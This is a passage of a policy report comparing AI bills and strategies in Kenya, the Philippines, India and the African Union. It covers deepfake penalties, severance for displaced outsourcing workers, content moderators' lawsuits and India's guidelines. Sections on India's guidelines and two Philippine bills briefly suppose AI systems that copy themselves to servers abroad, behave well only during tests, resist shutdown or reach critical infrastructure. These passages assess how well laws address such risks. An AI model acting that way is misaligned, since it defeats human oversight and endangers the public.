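This offence would cover the pornographic deepfakes of Angel Aquino and the imitation of Marcos's voice. It might not cover the video that Dela Rosa shared. If the students in it were wholly invented, the video used nobody's likeness, and the harm was to voters who believed that real students held those opinions. The clause could also be too broad. A comedian who makes a politician appear to sing about corruption has no consent either, and a prosecutor might call the result defamatory. Under the bill, the minister would set exceptions for legitimate image manipulation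 by regulation.

#### Penalties

Misusing a person's likeness would carry a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. The same maximum would apply to operating a system of unacceptable risk, deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment, or skipping the workforce assessment. Hiding required information from users or obstructing the Commissioner would carry a fine of up to one million shillings, six months in prison, or both. Directors and officers would be personally guilty of a company's offence if they knew of it and had not taken proper care to prevent it.

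Five million shillings is about 40,000 US dollars. Ngugi mentions an alternative fine based on a percentage of turnover, but the digest lists only fixed sums. He notes that Kenya's AI sector consists largely of startups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins. Such a company might not survive the maximum fine, and its directors live where the Kenyan police can arrest them. A large foreign developer could easily pay it. The fixed fines in the digest therefore give some support to the Senate committee's complaint about local developers.

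### Deepfakes and AI-aided crime in the Philippines

Philippine legislators have divided the same problems among several bills. Menon describes Senator Bam Aquino's Senate Bill 758, which would give people exclusive control over their image, voice and identity. Victims could claim compensation for emotional and reputational damage. Account holders would have to label AI-generated content or pay fines, and platforms would have to remove harmful material within 24 hours of a verified complaint.

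The deadline may help many victims more than the Kenyan prison term. The maker of a pornographic deepfake is often anonymous or abroad, and a criminal trial takes a long time even when the police find a suspect. The platform is easy to identify, and removing the video limits the damage. But the deadline's effect depends heavily on what counts as a verified complaint. If verification takes a week, the video will have spread long before the 24 hours begin.

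Senate Bill 1714, by Senator Robinhood Padilla, contains similar protections and extends them to commercial exploitation, fraud and threats to democratic processes. It would cover someone who put a celebrity's face in a fake advertisement or faked a politician's words to mislead voters. It also sets higher maximum fines for deepfakes made without consent.

Menon considers these bills especially important for women. She cites a 2019 estimate that more than 90% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without consent. Video generators have since improved and gained many more users, so the share may have changed. But the estimate helps explain why the bills focus on consent rather than election propaganda.

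House Bill 3905, by Representative Ziaur-Rahman Alonto Adiong, would treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance and raise the penalty by one degree. The Philippine penal code ranks penalties by degree, so a fraud that carries up to six years in prison might carry up to twelve if the offender used a cloned voice. The bill would also make companies liable if they knowingly or negligently allowed criminals to use their systems.

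That liability extends further up the supply chain than the likeness offences do. A prosecutor could ask whether the company that sold the voice-cloning tool had taken reasonable precautions, and the same question could arise if a general-purpose model helped someone commit a much more serious crime. The bill still requires a human offender, so it would add no liability where a system caused damage that nobody intended.

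When Menon wrote, both Senate bills were pending in the committee on science and technology, and Adiong's bill was with the House committee whose working group is preparing the substitute bill.

### What displaced Filipino workers would get

House Bill 252, the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Promoting the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has a sponsor's note that names two dangers, job loss and the fake Marcos recording. Its clauses cover work at some length but include nothing specific about deepfakes. They would create an Artificial Intelligence Bureau and require it to write rules "to prevent the displacement of workers" while keeping the benefits of the technology. The bill does not define displacement or set a penalty for companies that ignore the rules.

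Section 20 of House Bill 13, the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Establishing a Regulatory Framework* (2025), would entitle workers who lose their jobs because an employer installs AI to at least one month's pay, or one month's pay for every year of service, whichever is greater. A remaining period of six months or more would count as a full year, so a call-centre agent with three years and seven months of service would get four months' pay.

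The Philippine Labor Code already grants private employees this amount when an employer installs labour-saving devices or makes their positions redundant, so the severance clause changes very little for the call-centre agent. The bill does add coverage for public employees and a Job Displacement Program, through which the labour department would help dismissed workers find new jobs. It leaves the program's budget to the annual appropriations law.

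The sponsors' note also says the bill would bar employers from making decisions based solely on AI outputs, but no clause does so. The bill would instead require employers to write an internal policy on how staff may use AI, which is a much weaker protection. House Bill 57, better known for addressing more extreme dangers, also includes worker rights.

### Is AI taking outsourcing jobs?

#### Where the 89% figure comes from

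Philippine commentators often repeat that 89% of outsourcing jobs face a high risk of automation. The Inquirer piece attributes the figure to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, without giving a date. An article in the newspaper BusinessWorld places it among warnings from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) about generative AI. People Matters' *Which Philippine industries will be most affected by AI?* credits it to a 2025 IMF study.

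The number dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and comes from the ILO's research series *ASEAN in Transformation*. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated, for the American labour market, the probability that computers could take over each occupation within a decade or two, and counted 70% or more as high risk. The ILO's researchers applied these probabilities to Southeast Asian workers. The result was an estimate of technical feasibility, not a prediction of how many people companies would dismiss.

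The IMF study *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025) supports a milder version of the worry. It classes about a third of Filipino workers as highly exposed to AI, but rates around 60% of those as highly complementary, which means AI is likely to make them more productive. That leaves roughly 13% of all workers highly exposed without this advantage. Outsourcing has the largest share of jobs at risk of any sector.

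More recent ILO research also gives much lower figures. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) reports that the Philippines has the highest exposure to generative AI in Southeast Asia, and that women's exposure, at 40.3%, is double men's. But only 3.6% of Philippine jobs are in the category where displacement is likely, according to Context.ph's *GenAI exposure puts Philippine jobs at risk*. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) puts that share at 3.3% for the whole region.

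The 89% figure covers outsourcing workers and the 3.6% figure covers everyone with a job, so the two don't show that the risk has fallen. Roughly 50 million people work in the Philippines, and 3.6% of them is about 1.8 million, nearly as many as the whole outsourcing industry employs. Some of those 1.8 million work outside the industry, since banks and government offices employ clerks too. But the danger is concentrated in clerical work, and BusinessWorld reported that 37.8% of clerical support jobs are in the highest category.

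#### What has happened to employment

The Philippine industry has kept growing. Its contact-centre and business-process segment reached 1.68 million workers, according to a report from an industry association's press conference (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026). That was a gain of about 60,000 in 2025, the economist JC Punongbayan wrote in The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). Employment nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, to about two million, according to Fortune reporting relayed in Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Those were the first nine years of the period to which the 89% estimate applied.

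Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight consecutive quarters, most steeply in the latest one. It had never done so before in data going back to 2009.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the decline began in rich countries and some of the work there may have moved to Manila. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software helps with language. An American firm might therefore use AI to cut staff in Ohio and still hire more Filipinos.

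This gain may not last. Revelio found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries had also stalled or declined since the launch of ChatGPT, while other office work there kept growing. Its figures run into 2026, whereas the Philippine gain is for 2025, so the industry's count might miss a recent downturn. Large operators are also planning for fewer workers per customer. The head of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. The industry association has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits.

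Punongbayan adds that AI's effect can't be isolated from total employment, because companies might have hired more people without it. The industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but he thinks this is partly because the original target was too ambitious. Meeting it would have required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshore call centres could also reduce hiring, with or without AI.

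The evidence so far gives legislators good reason to prepare for AI's effects on Philippine outsourcing, especially on people who have not yet started work, though it does not show that AI has caused mass layoffs there. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of American payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers, largely because companies hired fewer of them. If the same happens in the Philippines, House Bill 13's severance pay will not help much, because graduates who are never hired have no employer to pay it.

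Retraining is not an easy answer either. Only 10.8% of the former call-centre workers whom Revelio tracked to new jobs in middle-income countries moved into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Punongbayan wants the government to judge training by whether people find and keep jobs. He also wants employers to pay for apprenticeships if AI takes over the simple tasks on which beginners learn. A legislature could write both ideas into a bill fairly easily.

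### The workers who train and filter

Kenya has also had a dispute about the work that AI creates. The contractor Sama employed people in Nairobi to review violent and sexual posts for Meta, Facebook's owner. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued both companies in 2022, alleging exploitation, poor psychological support and retaliation for trying to form a union. In 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued over their dismissal when Sama stopped moderating for Meta. They also accused Meta and a second contractor, Majorel, of blacklisting them.

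Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was a foreign company. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed the cases to proceed. The court did not decide whether the moderators' claims were true. By the end of that year, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in the case.

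Sama's work for OpenAI is a clearer example of AI work than Facebook moderation, which is only partly AI work because platforms also use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama had paid Kenyans less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of abuse and violence, which OpenAI used to train a filter for ChatGPT. Some of these workers petitioned the National Assembly that July to investigate their conditions, so Parliament knew of the problem well before Senator Nyamu introduced her bill.

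The bill does not appear to cover content moderators or data labellers. The Parliament of Kenya's digest mentions neither group, and the bill's workforce clause deals with people who lose work because of AI. The clause's specific remedy is retraining, which would not limit the hours someone spends watching killings or pay for a psychiatrist afterwards, though a lawyer might argue that AI also "impacts employment" when it creates a traumatic job. Moderators and labellers would still have to rely on general employment law. A labelling company could receive the Commissioner's incentives for AI that creates jobs, and the digest mentions no minimum working conditions for receiving them.

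## The view that falling behind is the greater risk: India and the development-first strategies

The bills in Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines deal mostly with harm that AI does to people. India's IT ministry, the African Union and Kenya's executive worry at least as much about countries having too little AI. On this view, a farmer who never gets a weather warning in her own language has lost something, even though nobody wronged her and she may never know it. Its main remedies are computing power, data, training and investment, and new laws can wait until existing ones prove inadequate.

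### The argument from exclusion and dependence

The argument begins with what poorer countries lack. Suppose a district hospital has an X-ray machine but no radiologist. A program that misses one tuberculosis case in ten might look dangerous in London, where a specialist could do better, but in the district hospital nobody would otherwise read the scan. A regulator who bars the program until it meets London's standard prevents some errors but leaves many more patients undiagnosed.

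The second worry is dependence on foreign suppliers. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, writes in a foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that a few global players hold most of the computing power, data and models. A country that rents all of these can lose access if a supplier raises its prices or has a dispute with the country's government. India also has no vote on US export rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including India, Kenya and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply.

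Foreign systems may also work badly. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) warns that applications from other regions often do not suit African cultures and infrastructure, and that developers lack data in many African languages.

On this view, early regulation makes both problems worse. Testing and documenting a product may cost a company with ten employees nearly as much as it costs Google. If the small company gives up, its customers turn to Google, and the country becomes more dependent. Kenya's Senate committee used part of this argument when it advised against Senator Nyamu's bill.

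This last step is the weakest, because a law can exempt small firms or apply only to the largest developers, almost none of which are in the countries making the argument. A lack of rules can also discourage people from using AI. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists the lack of responsive regulation as one of the barriers to adoption in Kenya. The district hospital, for instance, might not buy the X-ray program if it is unclear who is liable for a missed case.

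Exclusion and dependence also call for somewhat different policies. The quickest way to spread AI is to use American or Chinese models, which makes a country more dependent on them. India is trying to expand its own capacity at the same time. According to the guidelines, by August 2025 the government was offering startups and researchers subsidised access to about 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. It was also supporting four startups that were building Indian models, and it paid up to a quarter of their computing costs. By comparison, a single cluster owned by the American company xAI had about 200,000 such chips that year.

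In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans to guarantee GPU use for up to five years (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). The government had also suggested adding 10,000 GPUs and was exploring Indian chips for running trained models. These measures could help Indian researchers a great deal, but they would not soon make India independent of foreign frontier AI.

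### India's guidelines

The ministry's drafting committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandability, and safety, which the committee combined with resilience and sustainability. The most distinctive is innovation over restraint, under which, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

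Under this condition, a regulator with good evidence that a product is dangerous can still restrict it. But evidence about a new technology is usually incomplete, and the principle then favours letting the product go ahead.

#### Reliance on existing law

The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. An annex to the guidelines lists common harms and the laws that might already cover them. A deepfake that impersonates someone could violate the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the new criminal code. Training a model on personal data without consent could violate the data protection act of 2023, and false advertising about an AI product falls under consumer law.

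The list is less convincing on hidden bias. For discriminatory hiring software, it cites laws on disability, transgender people and wages, and a statute against atrocities towards certain castes and tribes. That statute targets people who abuse members of these groups. It is hard to see how a prosecutor would apply it to a program that had learned to reject applicants with certain surnames.

If Ana, the rejected loan applicant, lived in Mumbai, she would depend mainly on the Reserve Bank's digital lending rules, which call for transparency and accountability in automated decisions. The data protection act would give her no specific right to an explanation. The act was not fully in force when the committee relied on it. The ministry issued the necessary rules later in November 2025 and gave companies up to 18 months to meet the main duties.

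The committee did acknowledge gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include cyber cafés, but it is unclear how the term applies to a system that writes its own text. The Act protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, and the committee thought that many generative systems would not qualify for this protection. It also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex determination, because people could use AI that reads medical scans to learn a foetus's sex.

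#### The proposed bodies

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The government's existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, study risks and draft standards. The guidelines give none of these bodies the power to fine a company or block a model. Enforcement would stay with current regulators, such as the Reserve Bank for lenders.

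Under the guidelines, companies would mostly adopt safeguards voluntarily, encouraged by public certificates, technical help and access to supervised trials. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. The committee expected to make some voluntary measures binding as the industry matured, and hoped the database would show which rules India needed.

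### Loss of control on the Indian list

Loss of control is on the list. The guidelines sort AI's risks into six main categories:

1. malicious use, such as deepfakes and attacks on AI systems
2. bias and discrimination
3. transparency failures
4. systemic risks, including market concentration and geopolitical instability
5. loss of control, which "could disrupt public order and safety"
6. threats to national security

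Dependence is therefore also an official risk, under the fourth category. The shorter list in the document's overview covers five of the six categories, leaving out loss of control.

The committee had at least two different problems in mind. In a passage on the future, it wrote that advanced systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that cause a disruptive loss of control. This is close to the fears people have about frontier AI. Its later section on remedies is mostly about ordinary automation. There the committee called for human review of AI outputs at critical decision points, and for circuit breakers where software acts too fast for such review, as in high-speed trading. It also called for monitoring, testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

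Circuit breakers suit a malfunctioning trading program because the exchange can halt the market, but they may not stop a capable system that has copied itself elsewhere or learned to behave well during tests. The section does not address either possibility.

The guidelines do make one recommendation on loss of control, which is to "require human oversight and other safeguards", especially in critical infrastructure. Despite the word "require", this is not binding, because the whole document is advisory. Neither the guidelines' action plan nor the practical guidance for companies mentions loss of control, although the action plan does include work on risk frameworks and planning for future scenarios.

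The committee's method also makes it harder to account for loss of control. The committee wanted a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm, and advised regulators to prioritize "real and present" harm or threats to life, livelihood or well-being. Regulators can use a database of incidents to track how often deepfakes hurt Indian women, but they can learn little from it about a kind of accident that has not happened yet, such as a serious loss of control, which might be hard to reverse.

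The introduction is selective in a similar way. It cites a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others to support the remark that AI may outperform people in many fields within a decade. The guidelines omit the same survey's finding that more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### What Parliament has done

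India's Parliament has passed no general law on AI, but its members have introduced bills. In the Lok Sabha, the lower house, Bharti Pardhi of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill in December 2025. It would create an ethics committee, restrict the use of AI in surveillance and set fines of up to 50 million rupees. Shrikant Shinde, whose party is in the governing coalition, introduced a bill that would require the consent of anyone shown in a deepfake and create a task force on deepfakes. Both bills address the same harms as the bills in Kenya and the Philippines.

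Both are also private members' bills, meaning their sponsors are not ministers. Only 14 such bills have become law since independence, the last in 1970. The Lok Sabha normally sets aside part of Friday for private members' business and divides that time between bills and resolutions. A ballot decides which bills come up first, and most never get a debate. If one does, the minister usually responds and asks the sponsor to withdraw it. A sponsor who refuses needs votes from the government's majority, whose members can lose their seats for defying the party's instructions. Bills still pending in the Lok Sabha lapse when the house is dissolved.

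These bills can still put pressure on a government. In 2015 the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, passed a private member's bill on the rights of transgender people. The Lok Sabha never passed it, but the government introduced its own, weaker bill, which became law in 2019. Pardhi and Shinde might prompt a government bill in the same way.

Parliament's standing committees have more regular influence, although the government can reject their advice. In a September 2025 report on fake news, the committee on communications and information technology called for compulsory labels on AI-generated content and asked the government to consider licensing the people who create it. The ministry has since required labels, but its drafting committee advised regulators to avoid licensing unless they considered it necessary.

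Members can also question ministers. On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that existing laws and regulators were enough and that India did not yet need a single law for all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government named bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and limited transparency as harms. The article does not mention loss of control, which the government's own guidelines had listed six weeks earlier.

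### Binding rules on synthetic content

In February 2026 the ministry issued India's first binding rules specifically for AI-generated content by amending the rules under the Information Technology Act, which it can do without a new statute. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that the amendments cover AI-created or AI-altered audio and images that appear real. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements, and design or educational work done in good faith.

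Services that let people create synthetic content must label it prominently and attach data that helps trace its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that knowingly ignores these duties can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which gives even foreign companies a strong reason to comply.

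Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours, down from 36, if a court or a competent authority flags it. For intimate images, the person shown can complain directly to the platform, which then has two hours, down from 24. Both deadlines are shorter than the 24 hours in Senator Aquino's Philippine bill.

Because a company has only three hours to decide on a removal order, it will probably take down a satirical video of a minister before checking whether the order was lawful. Officials can issue such orders without going to court first, so the rule gives considerable power to a government that is often satirized. The ministry has since proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video.

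### India's turn towards a law

The government's confidence in existing law lasted less than a year. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that in April 2026 a new official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to call for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. By June there was talk of a bill before the end of the year. Anshu (2026), writing in Hindi for Business Standard, reported that officials wanted legal authority to hold companies responsible when their AI tools broke the rules.

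Krishnan, who had written the foreword to the guidelines, said in July that the time had probably come for separate legislation. Later that month, Ojha (2026) reported in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* that the government was reviewing AI companies' liability and might set a risk framework that they would have to follow when launching new services in India. Such a framework could reach foreign developers directly, unlike the voluntary measures of 2025.

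On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, covering safety and security, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes him calling deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". Two weeks later, EconoTimes reported, he said AI's risks now warranted a law, without explaining what had changed. He also wanted human oversight of all AI systems and urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

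The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption. Frontier AI is therefore affecting the timing of Indian policy, though it may or may not affect the law's content.

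### The African Union and Kenya

The African Union adopted its AI strategy in July 2024. It is not a law, but Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect it to guide the many member states still writing national rules. Like India's committee, they also expect existing data protection laws to do much of the regulating.

The African Union strategy devotes most of its space to opportunity. Of its fifteen areas for action, nine are mainly about using AI, building the capacity for it or paying for it. Four are mainly protective, covering governance, reliable information, ethics, and technical standards for safety and security. The other two concern regional cooperation and Africa's part in global governance. The chapters on benefits and capacity run to about 16 pages, compared with about seven for those on governance and reducing risk.

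Kenya's executive made similar choices in the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). Its pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance and ethics are among four supporting "enablers", alongside talent and investment. At the launch, minister William Kabogo said AI would automate some work but also create jobs, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*.

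Even the Kenyan list of citizens' concerns is partly about missing out. Three of its eight entries are unequal access to AI, falling behind in global competition, and the quality of public services. The drafters feared that talented people would leave if Kenya lagged, and they wanted Kenyans to produce AI as well as buy it. They argued that local development would also protect the country from foreign systems that do not fit its values. The introduction briefly discusses misuse, including automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance.

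The main risks or concerns that each document sets out differ more than their shared emphasis on development would suggest:

| Danger | India's guidelines | African Union strategy | Kenya's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job losses from automation | No | Yes | Yes, listed first |
| Foreign control or dependence | Yes, as a systemic risk | Yes, as a threat to sovereignty | Yes, including "data colonialism" |
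| Environmental damage | No | Yes, listed first | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No |

India's document is the only one of the three to list loss of control, which is odd given that its principles include "innovation over restraint". This may be partly because India's committee was writing about governance and gave most of its pages to rules, risks and institutions, while a separate programme pays for the chips. The African texts are development plans, so one would expect them to focus on opportunity. The number of pages each document gives to risk is therefore a poor guide to how much each government fears AI.

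The African Union also asked for more work on AI safety than might be expected from its list of risks. It called for African-led research on long-term risks, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace. It also wanted member states to write rules for the safety problems of "advanced and complex AI systems". A government that feared losing control of AI could cite that phrase to justify a law.

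### The objection that citizens go unprotected

Critics object that a country can promote AI for years while people harmed by AI wait for rights. The guidelines concede that voluntary commitments lack legal force and rely on audits, peer pressure and companies' concern for their reputations. Those pressures are weak when customers, like Ana, cannot see the harm.

The state can also cause harm. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that an Indian AI law should hold government to the same standard as business. This matters especially in a development-first country, where the government itself often promotes AI in welfare, health and policing. A widow whose food ration is wrongly stopped by an algorithm cannot switch to another provider.

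Defenders of the Indian approach can point to the rules on synthetic content, which the ministry issued three months after the guidelines. Brazil's bill has a much longer list of rights, but it has been in Congress since 2023, and those rights help nobody until it becomes law. The ministry could move quickly, however, because it already had a statute that covered online platforms. It has no equally convenient statute for opaque decisions about jobs and welfare, or for the development of frontier models.

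Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, complains that South Asian politicians are silent on AI safety. If safety includes deepfakes, he is wrong about India, where ministers and members of Parliament often discuss them. His case is stronger if he means catastrophe and loss of control, since the bills by Pardhi and Shinde address other issues and the clearest official Indian statement on loss of control comes from an appointed committee.

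Politicians might reply, as supporters of the Kenyan and Philippine bills do, that they should start with harms they have the power to reduce. That is a reason to spend more time on deepfakes, but it doesn't explain why they say so little about other harms. Indian companies and ministries will use frontier models even if India never builds one, so a failure abroad could affect Indian banks or power stations. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to help shape AI safety for emerging economies and suggested that India could start on this immediately through legislation.

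The other reply is that India always meant to revise its approach as the evidence changed. The committee called for periodic reviews and listed new laws for emerging risks among its long-term actions. By that standard, the government was following its policy when it changed its mind in 2026. But the public has not yet been able to comment on a draft, and a bill will take longer.

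## The view that catastrophe and loss of control belong in the law: two Philippine bills

India's guidelines list loss of control as a risk, but they are only advisory. Two Philippine legislators have raised the same risk in bills. Senator Pia Cayetano filed Senate Bill 25 on 2 July 2025 and warned in its explanatory note that AI might one day escape human control. Representative Raymond Adrian Salceda had proposed House Bill 57 two days earlier. His explanatory note is calmer and mostly about economic growth, but his bill's clauses address loss of control more directly than any reported from hers.

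The argument for such clauses is mainly about timing. A legislature can raise the penalties for deepfakes after a bad election and have the new law ready for the next one. It may get no second chance after an accident that kills millions of people, who could include people who have never used AI. Supporters therefore want a regulator to check dangerous systems before anyone uses them, and someone to be able to switch them off afterwards.

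### Senate Bill 25

#### Superintelligence and nuclear weapons

Most of Cayetano's note would fit any AI bill. The Inquirer's report *Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate* describes her hopes for AI in disaster response, farming and healthcare, and her worries about bias and about systems that confidently make things up. She then cites warnings from scientists and policy experts about superintelligence. She writes that a poorly secured or regulated superintelligent system might gain access to critical infrastructure and even nuclear weapons, and so threaten humanity's existence.

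The Philippines has no nuclear weapons, so this break-in would happen on another country's network. A Philippine law could directly prevent it only if someone developed or ran the system in the Philippines.

#### Scope and registration

The bill covers all types of AI, according to ABS-CBN's *Pia Cayetano files bill to regulate AI, create 'National AI Commission'*. It names superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It also covers foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The examples of foundation models include expert systems, a much older kind of program that follows rules written by people. The bill would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, uses or operates AI in the Philippines.

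Naming superintelligence in the bill helps because developers could not later argue that Congress meant to regulate only chatbots. But the published accounts of the bill mention no special duty for superintelligent systems and no test for identifying them. As far as these accounts show, a superintelligent system would go through the same procedure as a bank's fraud detection system.

That procedure starts with registration. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act (AIRA/SBN-25)* (2025), a new National AI Commission would then class each registered system as high, moderate or low risk. A high-risk system would need an algorithmic impact assessment, a data privacy review and a sustainability screening before the Commission authorised its use.

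This is stricter than Brazil's bill, which lets a company make the initial judgment about its own system. It also gives the regulator much more work. If every shop with a chatbot has to register, the Commission's staff could spend most of their time on harmless software.

The checks are also poorly suited to the danger in Cayetano's note. Neither a privacy review nor a sustainability screening, which presumably looks at things like energy use, would reveal whether a model can break into a military network. An impact assessment might, but only if the Commission told developers to test for it, because such assessments usually deal with a system's effects on the people it makes decisions about.

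#### The Commission and the penalties

The Commission would be part of the Department of Science and Technology and have "original and exclusive jurisdiction" over AI, ABS-CBN reported. It could also hear cases and impose administrative sanctions, according to NewsWatch Plus' *Bill seeks to regulate AI in PH*. Of the reported provisions, its power to withhold authorisation best addresses the note's warning, because the Commission could use it before any harm occurred.

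The criminal penalties are less suitable. The Inquirer's report gives these ranges, and a court could impose a fine, a prison term or both:

| Offence | Fine in pesos | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or deploying an unregistered AI system | 500,000 to 5 million | 6 months to 3 years |
| Using AI for disinformation, mass manipulation of opinion or unauthorised surveillance | 1 million to 5 million | 3 to 10 years |
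| Intentionally using AI to commit or hide crimes, or to harm life, liberty, property or national security | 2 million to 10 million | 6 to 12 years |

Cayetano wrote that the state must ensure AI never causes harm, "whether through intent or accident". But the offence with the longest sentence applies only to a person who intentionally misuses AI. In her nuclear scenario, the system acts on its own, and its developer may not have intended any harm. A prosecutor could charge a developer who failed to register the system, but that offence carries at most three years. If the developer had registered it and passed every check, none of these offences would clearly apply.

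The bill does better against deliberate misuse. Someone who used a model to build a pathogen would be intentionally harming life, and if anyone died, the court would have to sentence them in the highest part of the range. But murder already carries a much longer sentence in the Philippines, so the bill would add little deterrence. The largest fine, 10 million pesos, is less than 200,000 US dollars, a small sum for a frontier AI company. The other penalties for not registering, loss of its business permit or government contracts, might matter more.

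### House Bill 57

#### The promised moratoriums

The Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Instituting the National Artificial Intelligence Code of the Philippines* (2025) contains the full legal text of Salceda's bill. Salceda opens its note with forecasts of AI's economic value, including up to 92 billion US dollars for the Philippines by 2030, and complains that the country's government is less ready for AI than those of Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand. The note does not mention superintelligence or extinction, but towards the end Salceda writes that the Code includes "moratoriums on emerging threats".

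A moratorium would temporarily stop everyone from building or using some kind of AI. The chapters on the regulator's powers, banned practices, particular sectors and penalties contain no clause called a moratorium. The nearest equivalent is section 7(e), which would let a new Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems "suspend, prohibit, or modify the deployment" of systems that pose a significant threat to safety, rights or national security.

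The Bureau could issue such an order before anyone was hurt. It might also issue one against a whole class of systems, which would work much like a moratorium. But section 7(e) covers only deployment, so it would not clearly let the Bureau stop a company from training a dangerous model. It also does not specify how long an order can last or what evidence the Bureau needs.

The Bureau would also lack independence. The secretary of information and communications technology would appoint its director and supervise its work, and the secretary's department would also build public computing facilities and support Filipino AI projects. A secretary who had just announced a large AI project might be reluctant to suspend it.

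#### The ban on systems that nobody can stop

Section 20(c) prohibits deploying autonomous AI systems "where there is no effective mechanism for human intervention". The bill defines an autonomous system as one that can operate without real-time human control and change its behaviour within limits. Its example of a forbidden use is lethal force by law enforcement, so Salceda may have been thinking mainly of armed police drones, but the wording could also cover an AI agent that runs a company's computers.

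Suppose a shipping company in Manila lets an agent order fuel and schedule its fleet. If no employee can interrupt the agent, the company is breaking the rule. The harder case is an agent that can be switched off in every test but later copies itself to rented servers abroad. The company had a mechanism for intervention and learned only afterwards that it was not effective. For the ban to prevent a loss of control, the Bureau would have to find such problems before deployment.

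The bill gives the Bureau some means of doing so. The factors that make a system high-risk include its degree of autonomy and a lack of meaningful human oversight. The Bureau could therefore class a general-purpose agent as high-risk even if nobody used it in a sensitive sector, and would then have to review it before deployment. This approach is better suited to loss of control than classifying systems by sector alone. Developers of high-risk systems must supply documents on the model's design, its training data, bias tests, how it reaches decisions and how it performs in use, but these need not include a test of whether the system would resist shutdown.

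Section 20(c) also has weak penalties. Section 32 makes some prohibited practices crimes, including social scoring and deepfake impersonation, punishable by six months to six years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million pesos, or both. It leaves out autonomous systems that nobody can stop. Someone who impersonates a senator with a deepfake could go to prison under the Code, while a company that deployed an uncontrollable armed drone would face mainly administrative sanctions, such as a ban from government contracts. Section 29 contains a general provision that violators may be criminally liable, but a prosecutor would still need to find a specific penalty, perhaps in another law.

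#### Power grids and water systems

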